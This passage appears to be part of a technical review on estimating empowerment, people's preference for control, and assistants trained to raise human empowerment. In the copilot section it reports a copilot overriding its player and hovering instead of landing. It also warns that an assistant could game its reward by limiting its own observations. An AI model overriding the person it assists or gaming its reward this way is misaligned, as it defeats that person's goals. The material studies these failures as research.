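The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the referees' reports on *AvE* (2020). One referee asked what a wheelchair using the proxy would do if its occupant could either use a pedestrian crossing or jaywalk. The crossing nearly always leads to the other side of the road, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so the algorithm above could well score jaywalking higher. After reading the reply from Du and colleagues, the referee considered the questions mostly answered and supported acceptance.

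There is some evidence that the proxy works in suitable conditions. Du and colleagues show that for a simulated pendulum, the proxy, like empowerment, is highest at the upright position. In a grid world where an assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way, the person escaped a corner and reached the goal in an average of 8.79 steps when the assistant used the proxy, compared with 5.24 when it counted distinct states. The proxy also helped real users land a simulated spacecraft. Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to future work.

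A designer with a simulator could remove the main fault just by running each random action sequence twice. Half the average squared difference between the two results estimates the noise variance, and subtracting that from the total variance leaves the signal variance. The Gaussian formula then gives roughly the right capacities for the two states above. The covariance method of 2013 also separates signal from noise, by fitting a linear function.

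### Guessing the action from the outcome

Variational methods use the other form of mutual information, H(A) − H(A | S′). They train a neural network to guess the action from the outcome. If ω(a | s) is the current mix of actions, and q(a | s′, s) is the probability that the network assigns to the action the agent really took, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a | s′, s) − log₂ ω(a | s)].

The difference between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, so the right side is a lower bound. Training repeats four steps:

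1. Draw an action or a sequence from ω and carry it out.
2. Adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to that action, given the outcome.
3. Use the quantity in brackets as the action's reward.
4. Adjust ω to make actions with high rewards more frequent.

The method doesn't assume any particular kind of noise, but the network has to learn how much noise weakens the evidence. For example, the two lamps that swap 10% of the time have a capacity of 0.53 bits. A network that assigns 90% probability to the matching button gives exactly this value. One that assigns 99% gives only 0.32 bits, because its rare mistakes lower the estimate so much, and one that always assigns 50% gives zero.

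In the random room, no network can score above zero on average over new runs, but it can on the runs it was trained on. A network that memorised which cell followed each of the 100 sequences would score about 6.6 bits on those runs, the same false result as the count. The score is therefore guaranteed to be a lower bound only when it is computed on new runs.

Mohamed and Rezende introduced the variational approach to empowerment in 2015 and applied it to high-dimensional problems with long horizons. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) points out that their score is open-loop. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) adds that variational methods need many samples and are often unstable in training. An estimate that is too low by the same amount in every state would do no harm, but the error can differ between states.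 An agent may therefore avoid a state only because the network hasn't yet learned to infer actions from their outcomes there.

### A missing term for random transitions

Gregor and colleagues let the agent react by replacing fixed sequences with options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop. In what Kwon calls the explicit version of their method, the designer sets the number of options in advance, so with 16 options the score can't exceed four bits. The implicit version removes this cap by treating the whole trajectory, every state and action until the agent stops, as the option. In a 25 by 25 grid without action noise, they report a score of 5.4 nats, equivalent to 221 final states. The agent learned to pass straight through narrow doors that a randomly moving agent rarely gets through.

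In the implicit version, the reward for a trajectory that ends in state s_f is

Σ log₂ [ q(a_t | history, s_f) / p(a_t | history) ].

Here p is the agent's policy, and q is the network's guess at each action, given how the trajectory ended. Kwon shows that the mutual information between trajectory and final state contains a second sum, which this reward omits:

Σ log₂ [ p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t, s_f) / p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t) ].

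This sum is zero in a deterministic world, where all these probabilities are 1. But if a door to a far room opens by chance one time in four, a trajectory that ends in that room required the door to open, so the missing term is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. Omitting these terms can only lower the reward on average, and the effect accumulates over a long trajectory. In Kwon's stochastic grid worlds, agents with the original reward failed to reach distant rooms.

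Kwon proposes two corrections. The first trains models of the transition probabilities, with and without the final state as an input, and adds the missing term. This requires knowing the number of states. The second doesn't, because it adds a little Gaussian noise to each transition and fits a mixture of ten Gaussians to the result. Neither corrected estimate is still a lower bound, so either can be too high if its models are poor.

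Whether the original reward was wrong depends on what it should measure. As a measure of control, it is better without the correction. A trajectory includes its own final state, so no noise is left to subtract, and the mutual information that Kwon wants to maximise is the entropy of the final state. If the agent stops after one sequence in the random room, a perfectly corrected estimate is 13.3 bits. The original reward, with a perfect network, is zero, because the final cell reveals nothing about the actions. The original reward closely resembles directed information, which separates reaction from influence.

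The correction can still help with exploration. In one of Kwon's tests, an agent moved through a stochastic grid of 35 rooms, earning 100 points for entering one special room and one point for entering any other. With the original reward added to the points, the agent settled for a poor solution. With the mixture-model correction, it learned to try for the special room and to enter the nearest ordinary one if chance put the special room out of reach. Kwon otherwise judged the methods by the entropy of the final states, which can't show whether an agent gained control.

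### Learning a Gaussian channel

Capacity is much easier to calculate if the outcome follows a bell curve around a value that depends on the action. Karl and colleagues train neural networks to give the mean and variance of the outcome for each state and action, so the noise can vary from state to state. They approximate the overall distribution of outcomes by a single bell curve and use a formula, without sampling, to calculate the average divergence between each action's bell curve and the overall one. They then adjust the distribution of actions to maximize this average.

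If the networks are accurate, the single bell curve can only raise the estimate. Suppose a switch sends an object ten metres to the left or right, with a noise variance of 1. The agent has two options, so its empowerment is one bit. A single bell curve with the same overall variance also covers the empty space between the two points, so the formula gives 3.33 bits. Karl and colleagues tested their method only on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics.

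Zhao and colleagues went further in 2020 and learned the whole channel from experience, including from camera images. Their method, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment, has four steps:

1. Collect starting states, action sequences and the states that follow.
2. Train networks that turn states and action sequences into short lists of numbers, called latent vectors.
3. Train another network to produce a matrix G for each starting state, so that G times the latent actions comes as close as possible to the latent final state.
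4. Calculate the capacity from G with a limited amount of action power, as in the covariance method of 2013.

In the random room, the best prediction is the same for every sequence, so with enough data both G and the estimate are close to zero. However, the algorithm as printed calculates capacity from G alone, assuming a fixed noise level. It doesn't use the size of the errors left over from step 3, which would reflect differences in noise between states.

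The method therefore ignores local noise, while the variance proxy gives noisier states higher scores. With an assumed noise of 1, the two states that the proxy ranked wrongly score 0.5 and 1.66 bits, which is the right order. But a state with a signal of 9 and noise of 9 would also score 1.66 bits, although its true capacity is 0.5 bits. It would rank above a state with a signal of 4 and noise of 1, whose capacity is 1.16 bits. Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, which can only be true where the assumed noise matches the real noise. They report that it needed fewer samples and trained more stably than variational bounds.

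### Predicting a summary of the outcome

By 2024, the leading variational method was Skillset Empowerment, which trains a separate guessing network for each candidate set of skills. This makes the lower bound tighter, but comparing thousands of candidates takes so many runs that the method needs a simulator. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, tried to do without one. A model of everything the agent sees is hard to learn when much of it is random, so their method predicts only a short code for the outcome:

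1. Carry out skills and store the action sequences and final states.
2. Train one network to predict a code from the action sequence and another to calculate a code from the final state.
3. Score a set of skills by the mutual information between skill and predicted code, minus the average divergence between the two codes.
4. Change the skills to raise the score.

The first term rewards skills that use different actions, and the second penalises differences that don't show up in the final state. In the random room, you can't tell from the final cell which action sequence led there, so with enough data the penalty is at least as large as the gain and the score can't exceed zero.

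Levy and colleagues tested their method in deliberately noisy worlds. In one, the agent moved within a coloured QR code whose pixels all changed after each action. Every run produced a new image, so counting distinct images would not have measured the agent's skills. Their method reached 4.2 nats, or about 67 distinguishable skills. Skillset Empowerment reached 3.5 nats with a perfect simulator and zero with a learned one. In a car problem without noise, their method and both versions of Skillset Empowerment reached about 6 nats, so the difficulty with the learned simulator came from randomness.

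These figures are variational lower bounds on the finished skills. The training score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Levy and colleagues prove only that it has the same maximum as the true mutual information under certain conditions, and they warn that with many skills it may count redundant ones as different. The skills are also fixed action sequences, so the method can estimate empowerment poorly over longer horizons, especially in very random worlds. The test worlds had few underlying dimensions because training needs a lot of computing power.

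Scoring only the inventory, as *Scaling Empowered Agents* did in Crafter, also makes estimation easier because it leaves out randomness in the rest of the scene, along with any influence the agent has there.

| Method | Assumption about noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Blahut-Arimoto with sampling | The model gives the right probabilities | Either direction from sampling; too high if the model understates noise |
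| Counting final states | There is none | Too low if some outcomes are rare; too high if outcomes are random |
| Variance proxy | Equal in every state and weak compared with the signal | Noise counts as control |
| Variational lower bound | Any kind, if the network learns its effect | Too low on new data; can be too high on training data |
| Implicit options, original reward | Transitions are not random | Below the entropy of the final state |
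| Implicit options, Kwon's corrections | Learned models capture the random transitions | Chance counts as control |
| Karl and colleagues' Gaussian method | Bell curve that can differ by state and action | Too high if outcomes form separate clusters |
| Zhao and colleagues' learned channel | Bell curve of the same size everywhere | Too high where the real noise is larger than assumed |
| Latent-predictive empowerment | Any kind, if a short code can capture what the actions change | Either direction in training; too low over long horizons |

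## Whether people value control apart from variety of outcomes

An assistant that raises a person's empowerment is useful only if people want control. They might just like variety, in which case lights that flash at random would please them as much as lights they could switch themselves. Psychologists have tested this with gambling games in which they vary how much control a player has while keeping the variety of outcomes the same.

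### Instrumental divergence

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, measure control by the distance between the outcome distributions of the available actions. If two actions lead to outcome o with probabilities P₁(o) and P₂(o), and P*(o) is the average of the two, the instrumental divergence is

D = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂ [P₁(o)/P*(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂ [P₂(o)/P*(o)].

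This is zero if the actions have identical distributions and one bit if they have no outcomes in common. It is also the mutual information between action and outcome for someone who uses each action half the time. P* is then the overall distribution of outcomes, and splitting the logarithms gives

D = H(P*) − ½ [H(P₁) + H(P₂)],

which is variety minus noise. Empowerment, which uses the best mix of actions, can be higher than this but never lower.

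Suppose one slot machine gives a blue token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, while another gives green 70% of the time and red 30%. If a player uses both equally often, the tokens have 1.58 bits of variety and 0.88 bits of noise, so the divergence is 0.70 bits. Empowerment is also 0.70 bits, because the machines differ only in whether the more likely token is blue or green, which makes an even mix the best one.

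### Choosing a room to gamble in

Mistry and Liljeholm gave 24 students four of these machines, two of each kind. The students practised until they could estimate every probability to within 0.2. Then, in each of 36 rounds, they chose between two rooms, each containing two machines, and played six times in the one they chose. Some rooms had two different machines, with a divergence of 0.70 bits, and others had two identical ones, with a divergence of zero.

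In 12 of the rounds that offered one room of each kind, blue and green tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1 in imaginary money, so every machine paid $1.70 on average. The students chose the room with different machines significantly more often than chance. The effect size was d = 1.02, meaning the average preference was about as large as the standard deviation between students.

This result doesn't yet separate control from variety. Mistry and Liljeholm held what they call outcome entropy constant at 0.88 bits, but that measures only the noise of each machine. A room with different machines could produce three colours and one with identical machines only two, so a student who liked seeing more colours would have made the same choices. Some people do like variety for its own sake. Mistry and Liljeholm cite experiments by Ayal and Zakay in which people preferred betting on a mixture of dice,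 roulette and cards to betting on repeated rolls of the same dice, even at a lower expected payoff.

In a second experiment with another 24 students, Mistry and Liljeholm therefore added rooms where a computer played the two machines in turn. In these rooms, the student still saw the same variety of tokens but had no control.

| Machines in the room | Who plays | Variety (bits) | Student's control (bits) |
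|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Student | 1.58 | 0.70 |
| Different | Computer | 1.58 | 0 |
| Identical | Student | 0.88 | 0 |
| Identical | Computer | 0.88 | 0 |

Students chose the room with different machines more often when they would be playing in it themselves than when the computer would (d = 0.49). When they had to choose between different machines that the computer would play and identical machines that they would play themselves, they showed no preference. Mistry and Liljeholm conclude that variety loses its appeal without control. But the same pattern would appear if students liked variety and, separately, liked playing for themselves, since the two preferences would add up in the first case and cancel out in the second.

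Choices between rooms with the same kind of machines are better evidence, because both options have the same variety. Students preferred playing over watching more strongly when the machines were different than when they were identical (d = 0.45). This suggests that they cared about whether their choices affected the outcomes. However, the result is not very secure, because the p-value was about 0.04 and there were only 24 students.

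Every machine in both experiments was equally noisy, so neither tested how people respond to noise. Empowerment is the same for two reliable actions as for two doors that each lead to a random spot in a separate room, but the experiments can't show whether people would be indifferent between them.

### Control for its own sake or for money

The students also had a financial reason to want control. The value of the tokens changed about every four rounds, always after the student had chosen a room. If red tokens rose to $3 and blue ones fell to $1, for example, the machines that mostly paid green were worth $2.30 per play and the others $1.60. A student in the flexible room, which had one machine of each kind, could switch to the better one, while a student with identical machines might have only the worse kind. The flexible room was therefore worth 35 cents more per play on average after such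 a change.

Average earnings in the rounds with equal values were nearly the same in both kinds of room ($10.84 and $10.72), but students who had seen values change might still have wanted to be prepared for another change. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference for control might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed fixed.

They also suggest that students sacrificed money for control, because students showed no clear preference for a room with two $2.30 machines over one whose machines averaged $1.95. But the second room also had a $2.30 machine, so a student who played only that machine would have sacrificed no money.

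Norton and Liljeholm repeated the experiment in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments* (2020), with 26 participants in a brain scanner who could win up to $15 of real money. Participants again chose the room with different machines more often when they could play in it themselves. Norton and Liljeholm compared three models of these choices. One counted only the average payoff of a room, another gave credit for how often the participant picked the better machine, and the last added a bonus for instrumental divergence. The model with the bonus fitted best when control was available, and activity in two regions of the prefrontal cortex followed its values more closely than those of the model based on average payoffs.

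All three models used the token values from the previous round, so none allowed for a participant who was planning for the next change. Liljeholm (2022), in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, added a model of such a participant. It computes the payoff from the better machine for each of many possible combinations of token values, from −$3 to $3 per token, and averages these payoffs. The average is about $0.80 per play for the two different machines in the 2016 study. It is zero for two identical machines, because the gains and losses cancel out. A person who plans this way will seek control even if they don't value it for its own sake.

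Liljeholm tested the models on 120 people online, who received $5 and could earn up to $7 more. They learned the token values only after choosing a room. The planning model fitted their choices better than a model with a bonus for divergence, although part of that gap is a fixed penalty for the bonus model's extra parameter. The planning model also fitted better (d = 0.41) than a model with the same number of parameters that included only past earnings and a preference for free choice.

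The planning model is similar to POWER, the average value an agent could attain given a random goal. The result therefore gives some support to measuring control by what it lets a person achieve rather than in bits. It is also relevant to danger, because participants responded more strongly to extra divergence when it let them avoid one colour completely. That colour might cost them money, a risk that a score in bits does not reflect.

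The preference was small. Participants chose the room with greater divergence 58% of the time when they could play in both rooms, and 54% of the time when the computer played in both. The differences in control were also much smaller than in 2016, no more than 0.29 bits. Contrary to the planning model, people avoided rooms with identical machines even when the computer was playing, perhaps because those machines were slightly less predictable or because having two the same looked dull.

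### Making elements in a video game

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for empowerment in the online game Little Alchemy 2, which offers far more options than the gambling rooms. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. Every new element stays in the player's inventory. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The data covered 29,493 players who tried about 4.7 million combinations over three weeks in 2019.

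Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of other elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay produces a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while combining life with space produces an alien, which leads to only one. The game has a fixed set of recipes, so the same combination always has the same result. As on the deterministic grid, counting outcomes is enough to measure control, so the study can't show whether players want control or just a larger number of possible outcomes.

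Players don't know the recipes in advance, so Brändle and colleagues had to approximate what a player might expect. They trained one neural network to predict from the elements' names whether a combination would work, and another to predict what it would make. They then averaged the empowerment of the possible results, weighting each by its probability. This resembles the expected empowerment of an action, except that the uncertainty comes from the player's ignorance rather than chance.

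To compare explanations for players' choices, they paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, and used regression to see which scores predicted the choice. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38, while uncertainty (a preference for elements the player had seldom used) had a coefficient of 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element.

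A simpler explanation is that players choose combinations they expect to work. Brändle and colleagues tested this by comparing each successful choice only with other successful combinations, and each failure only with other failures. Empowerment, now calculated from the true recipes, still predicted choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. This coefficient isn't strictly comparable with the original one because they come from different versions of the model. Still, much of the original effect probably came from players wanting combinations to succeed. Players also strongly favoured elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves these on the screen after a failed attempt.

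Other motives could produce similar behaviour. Brändle and colleagues mention that a player might pursue a goal, such as making a solar cell, or try to learn how the game works. *Leveling up fun* describes experiments in which learning progress seemed to affect how long people kept playing a game.

The clearest test of whether knowledge matters used two smaller games with identical recipes. One had ordinary names and pictures, and the other had nonsense names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment predicted choices in the ordinary version (coefficient 0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). Players of the scrambled game couldn't recognise their options, like the person facing 100 unlabelled buttons. Players of both games received ten cents for each new element, so in the ordinary version an empowering element was a way to earn more money.

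### Exploring without a goal

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring actual channel capacity. They let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. From each player's record, they estimated how likely each action was to lead to each result, calculated the empowerment of every state with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and added up the scores. They treated actions that a player hadn't tried in a state as having random results.

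Adults and children with higher total empowerment tended to reach more of the game's milestones. But this doesn't show that they were seeking empowerment. A player who visits more states and tries more actions will usually have a higher total, whatever their motive. Artificial agents trained to seek novelty even had higher empowerment than the children, although they weren't rewarded for empowerment.

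Milestones also correlated with the variety of states visited, in both adults and children. They correlated with a measure of new information in adults, but not consistently in children. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* compares adults and children in Little Alchemy because earlier research had found that children are more likely than adults to seek out uncertainty. A person exploring may prefer an unpredictable option for what they can learn from it, even if it gives them less control for now.

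According to Lidayan and colleagues, Yiu and colleagues found in experiments that children and adults use empowerment as a cue to what causes what. This is evidence that people notice control, but it doesn't show that they want more of it. Salge and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration.

### When people want less control

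Forstmann, Wolfensteller and colleagues (2008) point out in *When the Choice Is Ours* that people sometimes prefer to leave a decision to somebody else. Perrykkad, Robinson and Hohwy (2022) argue in *Foraging for the self* that people may choose an environment because it helps them manage uncertainty about what their own actions do. Their example is someone who turns down a well-paid promotion because they lack confidence, not because they fear responsibility. The promotion might still raise that person's potential empowerment.

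In Liljeholm's experiment, people who scored higher for unusual perceptions and beliefs had a weaker preference for playing themselves (a correlation of −0.34). Liljeholm suggests that they may feel in control even where they have none, so real control would stand out less to them. Feelings of control also matter in betting. *Agency Modulates the Lateral and Medial Prefrontal Cortex Responses* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2013) found that people bet different amounts on a hidden card depending on whether they or a computer guessed where it was.

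An assistant can't assume that people who feel in control have actual influence, or that everyone wants as much influence as possible. Participants in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) preferred an AI partner whose behaviour they could adjust, but their preference in a game doesn't show how much they would want to decide for themselves elsewhere.

### From tokens to serious risks

These experiments give some evidence that people will choose control when they risk little by doing so, but they don't show how much danger people would accept for it. Participants stood to lose imaginary money or part of a small bonus, and could soon play another round. Players of Little Alchemy 2 never lose an element they have made, and players who die in Crafter start again. None of the games had a dead state that ended a person's choices for good.

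Norton and Liljeholm's model values control in money, adding a certain amount to a room's value for each unit of divergence. But an assistant can't use an amount fitted to choices over a few dollars to determine how many bits would justify a 1% risk of death. Someone who picks the flexible room in a casino might still want a railing on a platform or ask a surgeon to decide on an operation. Studies of real medical or safety decisions would be more informative about such cases, especially if they varied the risk of permanent harm separately from the number of options and the reliability of each one.

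## Assistants for robots and shared control

Since 2020, researchers have trained several assistants to raise a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. Other assistants usually infer the person's goal from their behaviour and help with that. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) still takes this approach. Its robot arm forms a set of likely goals, infers which one the person has, and turns it into movements that the person can override. Such an assistant can go wrong if the person's goal isn't in the set. An assistant that raises empowerment doesn't have to infer the goal, but it needs a score for empowerment that works in its environment, and the experiments so far have involved little randomness.

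*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an early example of rewarding a robot for the empowerment of the people it moves among. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would tend to push people away. A few months later, Du and colleagues reported successfully testing human empowerment as an objective with real users, and believed they were the first to do so.

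### Moving blocks out of the way

The assistant of Du and colleagues maximises the discounted sum of

R = R_task + c × E_human.

The first term covers anything the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c sets the weight on the person's empowerment.

They first tried this in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who heads straight for a goal. The assistant can move the blocks and see everything except the goal. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and counting the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. The table gives results from 100 trials with random goals, with the person starting in the centre and a block on each side. A trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

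| Assistant | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Maximises the variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference was the best method when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. Its low step counts in the other two cases are misleading because they leave out the failures. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the assistant that considered all cells would average about 501 steps.

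The failures happened when the assistant put a block on the goal. The person waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block to free the person's path. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. When the person started in a corner, the gap was smaller: goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time, empowerment 100% and the proxy 99%.

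Du and colleagues describe no chance events in this world after a trial starts, so counting final arrangements is a reasonable way to measure empowerment here. The experiment tests how assistants cope with an unknown goal, not with noise.

### Sharing the controls of a spacecraft

Du and colleagues ran their test with real users on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program receives each of the player's commands and may replace it with another. Its input includes the player's last 20 commands but not the position of the flags.

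Du and colleagues trained one copilot only on the game's rewards, which include landing between the flags, and another on the same rewards plus an empowerment bonus. A referee of the paper pointed out that both copilots could therefore learn to infer the goal from the player's commands. The experiment tests what an empowerment bonus adds to a goal-directed copilot, not what empowerment achieves alone.

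The bonus was the variance proxy, computed from the final positions of ten random trajectories. For a one-dimensional normal distribution, a variance estimated from ten trajectories is typically off by nearly half, although these errors partly cancel out over a long training run.

The first pilots were programs with different faults. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each type.

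| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy: repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy: gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The Noisy pilot did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than alone, but landed nearly three times as often with the bonus. This may be because the bonus favours slow, stable flight, which leaves more time to correct a wrong command. The ten trajectories used to calculate the bonus follow random commands no matter who is flying, so a given position and speed earn the same bonus with a perfect pilot as with a Noisy one.

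Twenty people then played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). Both copilots had trained with the Laggy pilot, for which the bonus had made no real difference, so the simulations would not have predicted such a large gain. Another referee doubted that the copilots learned much from the 50 games with each person, which Du and colleagues didn't test.

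The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without. The p-value was 0.025, or 0.175 after correction for the number of questions. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. But players rated the copilot with the bonus higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). Some said it kept the lander steadier but gave them less control of the side thrusters.

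### A copilot that prevents landing

When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can still move in many directions, so random commands spread it over a wide range of positions. It has less room to move near the ground, and commands have no effect once the game ends, whether the lander has landed or crashed. The empowerment bonus therefore discourages safe landings as well as crashes, and only the task reward distinguishes them.

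As an invented example, suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, the variance score while hovering is 20, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering indefinitely is then worth c × 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000c points. With c = 0.001, this is 2 points, and the copilot lands. With c above 0.05, hovering is worth more than landing, so the copilot keeps the lander manoeuvrable instead of helping the player land. Any task that ends when the person succeeds has a similar threshold.

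Du and colleagues chose c = 0.001 by testing which value from 0.00001 to 10 performed best with the simulated pilots. They could do this because they knew the pilots wanted to land. A designer who doesn't know what people will want can't tune c this way.

The same conflict arises whenever people give up options to get something they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a family with a new child, which has fewer holiday destinations to choose from. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

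### Counting choices instead of control

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching, without a simulator or a list of the other agent's possible actions. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and propose three ways to score its choice in a given state:

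- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, under the policy it actually follows.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice is H(S′) without subtracting H(S′ | A). Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that it equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and their outcome only if transitions are deterministic. If a hidden coin toss picks the lamp, entropic choice is one bit although the person has no control. It can also reward a helper for sabotaging a reliable panel. If the person always presses the left button, entropic choice is zero, and rewiring the panel to light a random lamp would raise it to one bit.

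Immediate choice depends only on how undecided the leader is, not on noise in the world. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a leader that picks better actions more often than worse ones. If one action is clearly best, the leader nearly always takes it, and the score is close to zero. If nothing the leader does makes any difference, all actions are equally good, so it picks at random. A completely helpless leader would therefore get the highest possible score, as if it were completely free.

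This problem did not show up in their experiments. In a foraging game where two agents have to cooperate to pick apples, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner, and the leader earned 94% of the possible reward. With a partner that moved at random, those figures fell to 19% and 4%. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while captures are rare.

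A failure similar to hovering occurred in their small grid worlds. In one, the leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have fewer choices inside. With a longer horizon and a high discount factor, it stayed out of the way.

The method of Du and colleagues did badly in these grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The method opened a door for the leader only with a horizon of 3, but with that horizon it also blocked the dead end, so none of the three horizons worked in both cases. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the variance proxy partly measures the helper's own freedom to move. Their entropic score avoids this by treating the helper's actions as known, which excludes variation caused by the helper but still counts variation caused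 by chance.

### Influence under a person's real behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, keep the noise term but drop the search for the best mix of actions. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment:

E_eff = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(A_t; S₊ | s_t).

A_t is the person's action at step t, and S₊ is the state at a random later time, about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead on average. The mutual information is calculated for the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. Options the person never uses therefore add nothing, so a railing no longer lowers the mutual information by removing the option to step off a platform on purpose.

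One way a person's errors affect this score is that mistakes they make after making a choice act as noise. Suppose a person chooses one of two corridors but wanders into the other 10% of the time before reaching the end. Their choice then carries 0.53 bits of information about where they end up, instead of one bit. An assistant that helps them stay in the corridor they chose raises the score.

Mistakes in the current action are different, because the formula uses the action the person took, not the one they intended. Suppose someone wants the red lamp half the time and the green lamp the other half, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Each button still gets half of the presses and lights its own lamp, so the score is one bit, the same as for someone who makes no mistakes. If the person always wants red, the score is zero with perfect accuracy and 0.47 bits with a 10% error rate,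 so an assistant that helped this person press the right button would lower its own reward.

Dropping the best mix also weakens the causal interpretation of empowerment. Suppose a person takes an umbrella when they see dark clouds. If the clouds aren't part of the state s_t that the assistant observes, taking the umbrella carries information about later rain, and the formula counts this as influence. Myers and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both agents observe the same state. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might earn reward without helping. In the umbrella example, it could do this by not observing the clouds.

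### Learning to measure it

Myers and colleagues call their method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It repeats four steps:

1. Let the person and the assistant act together, and store what happens.
2. Train one network to summarise the current state and both agents' actions, a second to summarise the state and the assistant's action only, and a third to summarise a later state. The training adjusts them so that the first two summaries match the later state that really followed better than later states from other examples.
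3. Use the matches to estimate log [P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action)], and give this to the assistant as its reward.
4. Update the assistant's policy to earn more of this reward.

The reward measures how much the person's action raised the probability of what happened next. Suppose a person uses two buttons equally often and each lights its own lamp 90% of the time. The reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits when the right lamp comes on and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits when the wrong one does, which averages 0.53 bits. If a coin toss picks the lamp, both probabilities are 0.5 and the reward is always zero. With accurate networks, the method therefore handles noise correctly even if the noise varies from state to state, which the variance proxy can't do.

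Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. For a sufficiently long horizon, under certain assumptions,

√E_eff ≤ (β/e) J,

where J is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is how reliably they choose better actions. With β = 2 and an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats, for example, the average reward is at least 0.68. The theorem assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state stays reachable in the long run. The second assumption excludes dead states, so the theorem gives no guarantee about an assistant that has to keep someone alive.

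The proof also relies on a limit in which the distant future no longer depends on any single action. In that limit, an action carries information about the future only because it reveals the person's goal, whereas pressing a button carries information about a lamp because it affects the lamp.

In the block-moving world of Du and colleagues, ESR and the earlier method eventually performed about equally well with two blocks, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than an assistant moving at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate people's behaviour. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

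| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR performed best in all three. In the Cramped Room, both of the other trained assistants did worse than the random one, so training an assistant on a badly estimated objective can be worse than having it act at random.

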